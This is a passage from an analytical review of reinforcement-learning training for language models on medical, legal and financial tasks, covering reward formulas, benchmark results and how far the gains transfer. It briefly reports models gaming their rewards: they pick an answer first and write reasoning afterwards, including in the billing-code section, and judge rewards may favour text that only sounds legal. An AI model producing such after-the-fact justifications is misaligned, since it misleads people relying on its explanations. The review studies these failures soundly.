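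The models may also have seen the test questions before. MedQA was public long before developers built the Llama and Qwen models used here, and companies pretrain such models on huge amounts of web text. Chen and colleagues removed any training question that shared 64 consecutive characters with a test question. This protects against overlap in their own training data, but not against test questions that were already in Llama's pretraining data.

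Earlier exposure to the exam questions would raise scores both before and after training, so it wouldn't necessarily inflate the gain, but it could if training made the model better at recalling answers it had half memorised. The MedXpertQA results are somewhat reassuring, because small models still improved by seven to nine points on questions that had been reworked to reduce this kind of leakage.

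The exam gains seem to depend on training with exam-like questions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on a single diagnostic task. Its score fell from 53.5 to 52.5 per cent on the English MedQA questions and rose from 82.8 to 82.9 per cent on the Chinese ones.

### New ability or more reliable answers?

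*DeepSeekMath* suggested that reinforcement learning in mathematics makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without adding new abilities. Researchers test whether this also holds in medicine by comparing accuracy on one attempt with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If it holds, training should raise single-attempt accuracy but leave pass@k about the same.

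The most direct medical evidence concerns images. In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) compared a general model with two medical models built by other teams, one trained by SFT and one by reinforcement learning. They tested the models on twelve image classification tasks, such as identifying a type of blood cell, presented as multiple-choice questions. On blood cells, the general model scored 13.2 per cent, the SFT model 76.0 and the reinforcement learning model 14.0. Across the tasks, the SFT model did better with one attempt and with up to 16, while the reinforcement learning model often had a lower pass@k than the general model.

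Those two medical models had different training data, so comparing them reveals little about the methods. Jeddi and colleagues therefore ran their own reinforcement learning on three of the tasks, starting once from the general model and once from the SFT model. Single-attempt accuracy rose on the trained task, but the gain depended on the starting pass@16. On very different images, accuracy hardly changed and pass@16 sometimes fell. They conclude that SFT widens the range of questions a model can answer and that reinforcement learning makes it answer them more reliably.

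They recommend using the methods in that order. After reinforcement learning on 8,000 image questions, the SFT model's average over six tests rose from 62.2 to 64.9.

Other researchers interpret their own results similarly. *MedVLThinker* (2025), on another model for medical images, describes the improvement as needing one try where the base model might need several. In tests by Jeddi and colleagues, however, that model's average was about three points below its base model's. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 9.7 to 41.3 per cent on a task based on health records, and attributes this to better use of what the model already knew.

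*Knowledge or Reasoning?* found that the facts in a model's reasoning traces were slightly more accurate after reinforcement learning. This could happen without the model learning new facts, because it gets less reward when false claims lead it to wrong answers.

But pass@k is a poor measure of ability on multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 99 per cent chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts. With ten options, the chance is still 81 per cent. A high pass@16 therefore doesn't show that the model had the knowledge but failed to use it.

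A fall in pass@16 is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a model guesses at random on 20 four-option questions, making a new guess on each attempt. It gets about five right on a single attempt, and nearly all 20 right at least once in 16 attempts. If training makes it always give the same answer to a given question, it gets about five right whether it has one attempt or 16. Its pass@16 falls from nearly 100% to about 25%, although it has lost no medical knowledge.

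Open-ended questions would make a better test, because a model is unlikely to name chronic supraventricular tachycardia by luck. Chen and colleagues already have 40,000 such questions. Sampling many answers to some held out of training, before and after the reinforcement stage, would show whether the model had started to solve problems it could not solve before. Greater reliability would help users either way, since people usually ask a medical question once and read the first answer.

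## What has it achieved in law and finance?

Reinforcement learning has made small models better at predicting Chinese criminal judgments and at answering questions from China's national law exam. But most of the improvement often came from supervised training, and some of the apparent progress comes from starting with newer models. Work in finance uses similar methods but concentrates on calculations and exam questions.

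### Rewards built from court records

A criminal judgment records the law applied, the charge and the length of the sentence, so a court archive can serve as an answer key. In *JPO*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Chinese judgments from 2024 to 2026. Their model predicts the applicable articles of the Criminal Law, the charge and the prison term from the facts of a case.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on 239,515 cases. A larger model was given the facts and the court's decision in each case and wrote a reasoning trace in four steps: the relevant facts, the articles of law, the charge and the sentence. The smaller model learned to reproduce the trace and the decision. Reinforcement learning then used 9,691 cases.

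Three-quarters of the reward depends on how well the model's answer matches the court's decision. This part has separate terms for the format of the response, the articles, the charge and the sentence. The article term multiplies two fractions, known as precision and recall:

article reward = (correct articles / articles the model named) × (correct articles / articles the court applied)

Suppose the court applied two articles, and the model lists both plus one that doesn't apply. Two of its three articles are correct, and it has found both that the court applied, so it earns 2/3 × 2/2 = 0.67. If it had listed only one of the two, it would have earned 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. Because wrong articles lower the reward, a model can't earn the full reward by listing as many articles as possible.

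The charge term uses the same formula. Cases in this dataset average 1.04 articles and 1.02 charges, so most rewards are simpler than in the example. The right article alone earns 1, the right article with an extra one earns 0.5, and a wrong article earns 0.

For the sentence, Kang and colleagues give partial credit that shrinks smoothly as the error grows:

sentence reward = exp(−3 × |predicted term − actual term| / actual term)

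In one of their cases, a man pushed a neighbour during an argument over drainage pipes, and the neighbour fell and broke his leg. The court sentenced the man to 12 months, and the model predicted 10. The error is a sixth of the actual term, so the reward is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. A prediction of six months would have received 0.22, and 24 months would have received 0.05. Because the formula uses relative error, a prediction that misses a ten-year sentence by 20 months also receives 0.61.

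The smooth formula helps when every attempt is wrong. Kang and colleagues sampled five attempts per case. If all five are too low, an exact-match rule gives each a 0 for sentence length, so none is preferred over another. The smooth formula gives the closest attempt the highest score. However, it treats the court's figure as the only right answer, even though another judge might have given the man nine months.

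The remaining quarter of the reward covers the reasoning. A small part depends on whether all four steps are present and long enough. The rest uses statistics from the training cases to estimate whether the articles fit the facts, the charge fits the articles and the sentence fits the charge. The last score is highest for the most typical sentence for that charge. This discourages absurd predictions, but it also pushes the model towards the usual sentence even when the court had good reason to depart from it.

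On 20,396 test cases, the average sentence score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.21 to 0.42 with SFT and to 0.55 with reinforcement learning. A model that missed every sentence by 29 per cent would score 0.42, and one that missed by 20 per cent would score 0.55. The article score, which also combines precision and recall, rose from 0.62 to 0.89 and then to 0.94. The sentence score improved by similar amounts on an older collection of cases that the model hadn't been trained on.

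The test scores sentence predictions with the same formula as the reward, which could favour the trained model. Kang and colleagues therefore rescored the predictions with more lenient and stricter versions of the formula, and the reinforcement learning model stayed ahead.

They also added the parts of their method one at a time to a 3-billion-parameter model. After SFT, it scored 0.39 on sentences. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the outcome, raised this to 0.45. Adding rewards for reasoning and giving some tokens more weight than others raised it to 0.54. So a little under half of the gain from reinforcement learning came from checking the answer alone.

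A model could still score higher by learning the usual sentence for each charge and ignoring the details of the case. To test for this, legal experts changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model changed its answer in the legally expected direction 43 per cent of the time. This rose to 61 per cent after SFT and 83 per cent after reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the model had learned to use the facts.

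All the training cases had a single defendant, and most had a single charge. The 7-billion-parameter model's sentence score fell from 0.55 to 0.45 on cases with several charges, and to 0.35 on cases with several defendants. It still beat the SFT model by about 0.10 on both kinds of case, but the drop on cases with several defendants was larger than the total gain from reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding the reasoning behind an exam answer

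Exam questions give developers less to work with, because the answer key contains only letters. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, added a judge model that scores the "legal validity" of the reasoning as 0, 1 or 2. The judge looks for things like correct citations and a proper syllogism, in which a general rule and the facts of the case lead to a conclusion. The full reward is:

reward = 0.9 × correct answer + 0.1 × correct format + 0.1 × legal validity

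A correct answer in the right format scores between 1.0 and 1.2, while a wrong answer scores at most 0.3, so the judge model can't raise a wrong answer's score above a right one's.

However, the judge can have more influence than its weight of 0.1 suggests, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are correct and well formatted, and the judge gives four of them a 2 and four a 1. The rewards are 1.2 and 1.1, the mean is 1.15 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. On questions the model has mastered, the judge's scores alone therefore determine which reasoning becomes more likely. This is useful if the scores reflect sound legal argument, but harmful if they mainly reward text that sounds like a lawyer's.

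Cai and colleagues report that the model learned faster and reached higher accuracy with the validity score than without it. They acknowledge that they compared final answers and didn't assess the reasoning step by step.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal∆*, reward reasoning without asking a judge to read it. Their target is the problem that appeared in the medical experiments, where a model picks an answer first and then writes reasoning that has no effect on it. They measure how strongly the model favours its answer when it has the reasoning in front of it and when it has only the question. The difference is the information gain:

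reward for the answer = correctness × σ(0.2 × information gain)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reasoning makes no difference, the gain is 0 and a correct answer gets half its reward. A gain of 10 raises this share to 88 per cent, and a gain of −10 lowers it to 12 per cent. An answer with no correctness score gets nothing from this term, however much the reasoning supports it.

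Adding information gain to the reward raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average over five legal tasks from 70.5 to 73.5. About three-quarters of this increase came from one task, predicting court sentences, where accuracy rose from 56.2 to 67.1 per cent. But the measure captures only the model's confidence, so a misquoted statute that makes the model surer of the correct answer would raise the reward just as an accurate quotation would.

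Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, treat such extra rewards as temporary. Their main reward, for matching the answer key, stays on throughout. They switch on six others one at a time, including rewards for citing statutes in the right format, citing real statutes and reaching a conclusion consistent with them. Every so often they test the model on a separate set of questions. When its best score stops improving, they switch off the current extra reward, restore the best version of the model from that period and move on to the next reward.

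This is a sensible precaution, because a model that already cites correctly learns little more from a reward for citation format. But the whole reinforcement stage produced only a small gain, raising an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 76.7 to 77.9 on ChJGBench, a test built from 3,462 real criminal, civil and administrative cases.

### Training in stages and learning to search

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, arranged reinforcement learning as a course of five tasks, from reciting the law to drafting documents.

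| Task | Basis of the reward |
|---|---|
| Recite an article of a statute | Overlap with the official wording |
| List the provisions that apply to a set of facts | Precision and recall |
| Answer questions about a case | Correct choice among 16 options |
| Predict a judgment | Judge model's comparison with the court's decision |
| Draft a legal document | A trained model's scores against a rubric |

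Word overlap worked badly as a reward in Su and colleagues' experiments, but it suits the first task because the exact wording is the answer. The third task has 16 options, which makes lucky guesses much rarer.

For sentences and fines, Li and colleagues give full reward to any prediction within 10 per cent of the court's figure and none to the rest. If the court imposed 12 months, predictions of 11 and 13 both earn 1, but 10 earns 0, whereas Kang and colleagues' formula would give it 0.61. The 10 per cent band avoids penalising small differences within a judge's discretion, but a prediction just outside it earns the same as one that is far off.

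All these models answer from memory. In *LRAS*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to use web search, after finding that access to search alone was not enough. Of 705 exam questions that an untrained model first got wrong, it searched on only 202, and searching led to a correct answer on 58.

They first fine-tuned models on 2,675 examples that showed when to search and what to search for. For reinforcement learning, they chose questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly in fewer than four of eight attempts. After fine-tuning, the models searched more than once on fewer than 3 per cent of questions. Reinforcement learning raised this share to 49.7 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model. On questions with several searches, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 35.9 to 58.5 per cent.

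The tool searches the open internet, where past exam questions often appear with their answers, so some of the improvement could come from finding the answer itself instead of the relevant law. Repeating the experiment with a search tool limited to statutes and judgments would settle this.

### Which part of the training produced the gains?

The table separates the stages of training. The JPO row gives the sentence score multiplied by 100, and the other rows use each project's own tests, so the scores can't be compared between rows.

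| Model | Starting model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPO, 7B | 21.1 | 42.2 | 55.1 | 12.9 |
| Unilaw-R1, 7B | 46.6 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 2.4 |
| Legal∆, 14B | 63.5 | 67.6 | 73.5 | 5.9 |
| LegalOne, 8B | not comparable | 56.4 | 62.4 | 6.0 |
| LRAS, 14B | 58.9 | 63.8 | 67.5 | 3.7 |
| Hu and colleagues, 8B | 64.1 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 1.2 |

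Reinforcement learning helped in every row. How much it helped compared with SFT seems to depend partly on how many examples the model had already seen. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on 2.73 million examples from statutory law, and reinforcement learning then added little. Dai and colleagues used only 450 reasoning traces for SFT, and reinforcement learning contributed more. Their model averaged 72.0 with reinforcement learning alone, compared with 67.6 with SFT alone.

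The JPO experiments gave the opposite result. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.30 on sentences with reinforcement learning alone and 0.39 with SFT alone. But SFT used about 25 times as many cases, and the model was much smaller than Dai and colleagues'. Neither result shows which method is better in general.

Headline figures often combine several effects. Cai and colleagues report a final average of 53.2 for Unilaw-R1, but 2.8 points of that come from having other models criticise and revise several draft answers at answer time. Zhou and colleagues report relative gains of 8.2 to 32 per cent over the starting models, but the 8.2 per cent comes from supervised fine-tuning alone.

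The starting model also affects the results. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the 14-billion-parameter LRAS model beat Legal∆ of the same size by 10.4 points, but search and training don't account for the whole difference. LRAS starts from Qwen3, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 model behind Legal∆, and Qwen3 scored 1.9 points higher than the fully trained Legal∆ even before LRAS's training. Supervised fine-tuning then added 4.9 points and reinforcement learning added 3.7.

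Li and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more from reinforcement learning in law, but three model sizes and two benchmarks with conflicting results are too little to establish a trend. On the exam benchmark, models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters gained 1.5, 1.9 and 6.0 points, which fits the suggestion. On LexEval, they gained 3.5, 1.5 and 2.9 points, so the smallest model gained the most. Larger models have tended to gain less in medicine, which is another reason for doubt.

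### Would this work for case law?

Nearly all of these results concern Chinese law, where legislation is the main source of law and a criminal judgment cites the relevant articles by number. An article number makes a convenient answer because it is short and comes from a fixed list. Lawyers in England or the United States also rely on earlier court decisions, and much of their work is arguing about which decision governs a new case and how far its reasoning extends.

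JPO's article formula would work poorly for this kind of argument. Suppose a judgment cites six earlier cases, and a model supports the same result with three of those and two others that a lawyer would consider just as good. The model would earn 3/5 × 3/6 = 0.3. Developers could reward the outcome alone, such as whether an appeal succeeded, but a blind guess would be right about half the time, and the reward wouldn't measure the quality of the argument.

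Other parts of the work look easier to adapt. A search tool can retrieve judgments as well as statutes, and Dai and colleagues' information gain doesn't depend on the kind of law. Common-law countries also have plenty of legislation, including tax rules that programmers can partly turn into code.

There is little direct evidence so far. Hu and colleagues trained on 35,965 case-law examples as well as their statutory ones and report competitive results on selected tasks from LegalBench, an English-language benchmark. Software can score the answers to those tasks, so good results don't show that a model can choose between two plausible lines of precedent. Kang and colleagues say they have not tested civil cases or other jurisdictions.

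### Finance: calculations and advice

Two models from 2025, Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, established the usual training method in finance. Their developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on reasoning traces and then applied GRPO with rewards for format and correct answers. Both projects used FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company reports. DianJin-R1 also trained on Chinese financial exam questions and on customer-service conversations that may break compliance rules. Fin-R1's developers report that their 7-billion-parameter model came close to the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on financial reasoning tests.

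In 2026, Hayrapetyan and colleagues built classifiers that give developers an alternative to a few ready-made datasets like these, but the classifiers only expand the part of finance that the method already handles.

Calculations suit the method because the facts in the question determine the answer. If a company's revenue rises from 80 million to 92 million dollars, the increase is 15 per cent.

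A wrong method also tends to produce a wrong number. A model that divides the increase by the new revenue instead of the old gets 13 per cent and loses the reward. In a calculation with several steps, a mistake in any step usually changes the result, so a correct number is fairly good evidence of correct working, and much stronger evidence than a correct letter in a multiple-choice question.

The legal experiments included a similar task, calculating financial amounts in legal cases. Dai and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.8 per cent at first, 69.2 with SFT and 75.8 with reinforcement learning. The 14-billion-parameter model improved only from 76.8 to 79.4, so a precise reward doesn't guarantee a large gain when the model is already fairly good at the task.

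Not every numerical answer can be checked against a single correct value. A growth rate has one, but the facts of a case leave room for several reasonable prison sentences. Some financial figures, such as a company's debt, fall in between because analysts calculate them in different ways.

Advice is much harder to check. Suppose a retired teacher asks whether to move her savings from bonds into shares. The answer depends on her other income, her health, when she will need the money and how she would feel if the shares fell by a third, so two good advisers could recommend different things.

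A developer could wait a year and reward whichever advice made more money, but this would mostly reward luck. If shares rose by 20 per cent, advice to put everything into one company might earn more than advice to spread the risk. The developer could instead turn the case into an exam question with a stored answer. The reward would be easy to compute, but the model would learn what the exam writer recommends for a client simple enough to describe in a paragraph.

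## Do the gains carry over to subjects and question formats outside the training data?

Gains from reinforcement learning often carry over to other exams in the same subject and format. They carry over to other subjects much less reliably, and training in one subject sometimes lowers scores in another. Format also matters, and even changing the number of answer options can lower a model's score by several points.

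### A new test or a new task?

Researchers call a test "out of distribution" when it differs from the training data, whether slightly or greatly. Zhang and colleagues use the term for the MMLU-Pro health questions, on which Med-RLVR gained 8 points. Those questions come from a different source than MedQA and most have ten options, but the model is still doing the same task of reading a medical question and picking a letter. Naming the right drug without a list of options is a different task, because the model can no longer recognise the answer or rule out the alternatives.

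The word "task" is used equally loosely. *MedCalc-R1* (2026) studies generalisation "across tasks" by training a model on 38 of the 55 kinds of medical calculation in MedCalc-Bench, but an unfamiliar calculation still involves finding values in a patient's notes and putting them into a formula. *Med-R1* (2025) trains a model on one kind of medical image and tests it on seven others, and separately trains a model on one type of question and tests it on four others. In both cases the model still chooses its answer from a list.

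### Eighteen models and their starting points

The broadest evidence on new subjects comes from Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*. They selected 18 reasoning models with published reinforcement learning data from 466 candidates on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They ran 16 tests on each model and on the model it was trained from. Four tests cover maths, seven cover programming and five cover what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning: MedQA, PubMedQA, LegalBench, FinBench (financial problems) and TabFact (checking claims against tables).

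On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Models trained on maths, programming or both gained 11.1 points in maths and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 on the knowledge tests.

The averages depend heavily on a few models. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the subjects they were trained on. Two programming models from one family gained 30 and 25 points in programming. Without those two, the average change in the trained subjects is −0.2 points, while the average loss elsewhere is 3.7 points. A simple count is more convincing than the averages, since 13 of the 18 models improved more, or declined less, in their trained subjects than elsewhere.

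Some of the losses probably have little to do with reasoning. Skywork-o1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on maths and programming, scored 2.5 per cent on MedQA, while the model it was trained from scored 26.6 per cent. Random guessing would score far more than 2.5 per cent, so the scoring program probably couldn't find a usable answer in most of the responses. Users would still notice the problem, but it isn't evidence that the model lost medical knowledge.

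### Training on one subject at a time

The 18 models differ in their data, algorithms and settings, so Hu, Zhu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They used GRPO with the same settings to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces from R1. One copy was trained on 40,000 maths problems, another on 40,000 programming problems and the third on 40,000 questions from other subjects. The table shows scores in per cent on eight of the 16 tests.

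| Test | Before training | Trained on maths | Trained on programming | Trained on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
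| MedQA (medical exams) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Training on maths improved results on short programming tasks as well as maths. Under all three kinds of training, law scores barely changed, finance scores fell and PubMedQA scores rose. The drop on MedQA is hard to interpret because the starting model already scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions.

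The most surprising results are in the last column. The model trained on other subjects improved only on PubMedQA and lost over 10 points in finance, though it should have improved on the knowledge tests. It did learn from its training questions, since its average reward rose by 71 per cent. But those questions came from Su and colleagues' collection, which has no answer options, so MedQA's format differed from the training format even where the subject was familiar.

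The starting model also matters. When Hu, Zhu and colleagues repeated the maths training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its MedQA score rose from 20.1 to 53.5 per cent. The gain probably came from the model learning to finish its reasoning and give an answer the scoring program could read, since maths problems can't have taught it that much medicine.

Outside maths, the Qwen model lost 1.8 points and Llama gained 1.4. The researchers argue that the choice of model makes little difference, because in both experiments the gain in maths exceeded the change elsewhere by about five points. But someone deciding whether maths training would harm a medical model needs to know whether to expect a loss or a gain outside maths.

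The results from longer training are better evidence that training on maths makes a model more specialised. After 100 steps of maths training, the Qwen model had gained 1.7 points in maths and lost 0.3 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5.

### Do different subjects need different reasoning?

Hu, Zhu and colleagues think gains fade when the new subject needs a different pattern of reasoning. A maths problem or a program has a fairly fixed sequence of logical steps, while a legal or medical question may require background knowledge and weighing conflicting evidence.

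To test this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 problems from the tests, and GPT-4o labelled each step of the reasoning as, for example, setting up the problem, planning, calculating or checking. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of subjects using the Jeffreys divergence:

divergence = sum over step types of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

p and q are the shares of a given step type in the two subjects. The divergence is 0 when the two mixes of step types are identical and grows as they differ more. It was 0.18 between maths and programming, 0.29 between maths and the knowledge tests, and 0.69 between programming and the knowledge tests.

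This fits the finding that maths and programming practice help each other, but it doesn't explain why transfer would run in only one direction, because the divergence is the same whichever subject comes first. The model trained on other subjects improved by about a point on both maths tests in the table, while maths training did little for law and hurt finance. Hu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning includes the skills needed for structured problems. The labels also ignore content, so recalling the quadratic formula and recalling which antibiotics are risky in pregnancy may count as the same kind of step, even though practising one doesn't teach the other.

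*When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar imbalance with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on any one of maths, science, logic or puzzles raised its MATH-500 score by about 20 points, but its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly with training on those subjects. Almost any training may improve maths scores partly because these models' earlier training included so much maths that they need only a little practice to use it.

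### Maths training and medical knowledge

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* offers a closer comparison for medicine, between two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 that received the same medical training, first SFT and then reinforcement learning. One was the plain base model. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned the other on R1's traces, which were mostly about maths and programming. If general reasoning skill carried over to medicine, the second model should have had a head start.

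The model with extra maths and programming practice did much worse than the plain model. After SFT, the plain model averaged 52.8 per cent on five medical tests, while the other averaged 38.1. Reinforcement learning raised the plain model's average to 60.0 but lowered the other's to 31.5. This supports the conclusion in *Breaking Barriers* that reasoning practice in maths is a poor substitute for medical knowledge. It also suggests another reason for that study's odd results, because the study's main experiment used a smaller model from the same DeepSeek series.

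But the extra training in this comparison was imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which may damage other abilities more than reinforcement learning does. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared the two methods for teaching maths to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The version trained by reinforcement learning beat the better of two SFT versions by 4.1 points on maths tests, 5.1 on other reasoning tests and 24.0 on tests that involve little reasoning. Most of its advantage therefore came from keeping abilities that SFT had eroded.

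*X-Reasoner* (2025) is a partial counterexample. It combined SFT on general reasoning with reinforcement learning on maths, and the model improved substantially on medical tasks. We can't tell how much of that improvement came from the maths and how much from the SFT. Further training on MedQA improved the model again, so the general training hadn't made medical training redundant.

Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, looked for a similar divide within medicine. They trained a classifier to sort questions from 11 medical and scientific tests by whether they mainly require recall or reasoning. It agreed with expert labels 81 per cent of the time and put only 32.8 per cent of the questions in the reasoning group. The division is rough, partly because reasoning questions tend to be longer, and a model using only word count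 got 72 per cent of the labels right.

They then started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through SFT and trained copies of it with reinforcement learning on different sets of 7,627 difficult questions.

| Practice questions | Score on recall questions | Score on reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 60.5 | 47.1 |
| Mainly recall | 62.7 | 48.7 |
| Mainly reasoning | 63.6 | 49.0 |
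| Random mixture | 62.6 | 48.9 |

The choice of training questions made almost no difference. Training on recall questions improved results on reasoning questions nearly as much as training on reasoning questions did, although all the gains on reasoning were under two points and close to the margin of error. This suggests that a shared subject and format can matter more than whether a question calls for recall or reasoning. The results don't contradict *Breaking Barriers*, because all the training questions were medical and multiple-choice.

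### Changing the number of options

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, tested whether gains carry over between questions with different numbers of answer options. They took ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and deleted wrong answers to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. They trained a separate model on each of the five versions, including the original, and tested every model on all of them.

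| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen2, 2-option test | Qwen2, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3 | 52.4 | 77.6 | 46.7 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 58.6 | 68.7 | 50.1 |

Both models did better when training and test had the same number of options. Training Qwen2 with ten options instead of two lowered its score on the two-option test by 8.9 points, although the questions were the same. Multiple-choice training therefore partly teaches a model to choose from a particular number of options.

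The wrong options also affect how much the model can learn. Guo and colleagues describe the chance that flawed reasoning still leads to the right letter as:

chance of a lucky match = (1 − λ) × s + λ / n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the share of cases in which the model guesses blindly, and s is the chance that it prefers the right option for some other reason, such as the rest looking implausible. Suppose λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6. With four options, the model's chance of picking the right one is 0.43. Adding six more options without changing s lowers that chance only to 0.35, while keeping four options but writing better wrong answers that halve s lowers it to 0.28.

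Researchers had a language model write more tempting wrong answers for MedQA and kept those that misled the model being trained. In a sample of responses, the share with a right answer but flawed reasoning fell from 26 to 11 per cent. Compared with training on the original options, training on the new ones raised average accuracy over five medical tests by 1.7 points for Qwen2 and 2.5 points for Llama.

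### Removing the options

Training on open-ended questions can also improve a model's results on multiple-choice exams, as it did for HuatuoGPT-o1. Guo and colleagues trained models on the same MedQA questions with and without the answer options. With the options, Qwen2 averaged 40.9 per cent across five tests and Llama averaged 49.5. Without them, the averages were 40.8 and 50.5, even though four of the five tests were multiple-choice.

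Evidence that training on multiple-choice questions improves short answers is much weaker. Guo and colleagues used PubMedQA as their short-answer test, and this training raised Qwen2's score from 69.5 to 72.5 per cent but left Llama's almost unchanged. PubMedQA's questions only require a yes, no or maybe, so they don't test whether a model can come up with the name of a disease or a drug.

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) reports more encouraging preliminary results outside medicine. Training a model only to choose between complete responses substantially improved its performance on open-ended tasks. However, comparing two full responses gives a model much more to learn from than choosing among four drug names.

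Some developers now treat answering multiple-choice and open-ended questions as separate skills. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes training one specialist model to choose among options and another to answer directly. For the second, the developers removed the options from MedQA and dropped questions that no longer made sense, such as those asking for the least likely diagnosis. The paper cites an earlier project, Nemotron-CrossThink, in which training without options led to higher scores on two science tests.

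Researchers could easily test the missing direction, from multiple-choice training to open-ended questions. They could train a model on MedQA's answer letters, then give it held-out questions without options and have doctors or a reliable judge model mark its answers. For the pregnant patient with a urinary infection, the model would have to name nitrofurantoin or another suitable drug. Comparing the gains with and without options would show how much of the improvement depends on having a list to choose from.

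## Do the gains carry over to professional work?

The gains can carry over when the work ends in a recorded answer. Reinforcement learning made a small model about ten percentage points more accurate at assigning billing codes to real hospital stays, although the model needed a lot of supervised training first. The evidence is less encouraging when the model has to gather the facts itself. In simulated consultations, rewarding only the final decision taught a model to ask fewer questions, and it did worse on high-risk patients in two of three tasks. Some newer models do well on realistic legal and clinical tasks, but their published scores don't show how much this kind of training contributed.

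### What an exam question supplies

The exam question about the pregnant woman contains only the facts its writer thought relevant, and the only task is to choose the best treatment from a list.

In a clinic, the same woman might say only that it burns when she urinates. The doctor has to find out that she is pregnant, ask about fever and allergies, examine her and decide whether to send a urine sample to the lab. Nobody tells the doctor which of these steps will change the treatment. The doctor must also choose a dose and a follow-up date without a list of options.

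A model could therefore get much better at exam questions without improving at most of a doctor's job. *Breaking Barriers* also found losses in performance outside the trained subjects, which is another reason for caution, although its tests also consisted of self-contained problems.

### Billing codes from hospital notes

American hospitals assign each inpatient stay to one of more than 700 diagnosis-related groups (DRGs), which affects how much they are paid for it. A coding specialist reads the patient's records, identifies the main diagnosis or procedure, looks for complications and other illnesses that made the stay more demanding, and applies official rules to choose the group.

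Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs*, trained DRG-Sapphire, a 7-billion-parameter model, to do this. They used 236,192 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of real medical records, and tested the model on another 26,244. For each case, the model reads the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay, then writes its reasoning and a code.

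Choosing the correct code from the notes is harder than answering a typical exam question because the notes may not emphasise the condition that determines the code. For example, the correct code may be for sepsis when most of the text is about a urinary tract infection. There are also so many codes that the model will rarely earn a reward by guessing.

In the simplest version of the reward, a response with a broken layout scores −2. If the layout is sound, the correct code scores 2, a wrong code scores 0 and a code that doesn't exist scores −1.5. Wang and colleagues also tried partial credit. If the recorded code is for heart failure with a major complication and the model answers heart failure without one, the simple rule gives 0, while the main partial-credit rule gives 1.5 for the right diagnosis.

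Partial credit didn't help in experiments on a smaller dataset. The model trained with it chose the correct code 38.5 per cent of the time, against 40.1 per cent with the simple rule, and was no better at identifying the main diagnosis. The researchers suspect that partial credit lets a model settle too early for the parts of the answer that are easy to get right.

The final DRG-Sapphire model was correct on 54.8 per cent of test cases. The best earlier model, DRG-LLaMA, scored 53.9 per cent with supervised training alone. DRG-LLaMA outputs only a code, so DRG-Sapphire's main advantage is that it also explains its answer. Four physicians read its reasoning on 30 cases and gave it a median rating of 4 out of 5 for both accuracy and helpfulness, despite some factual errors.

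However, the explanation may not show how the model chose the code. During training, the model often drifted towards stating the code first and explaining it afterwards, as the Med-RLVR model did with its exam answers. When Wang and colleagues penalised this, accuracy fell from 38.5 to 35.5 per cent. An explanation written afterwards can still help a coder find the relevant passage in the notes, but it is weaker evidence that the code is right.

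### How much supervised training the coding model needed

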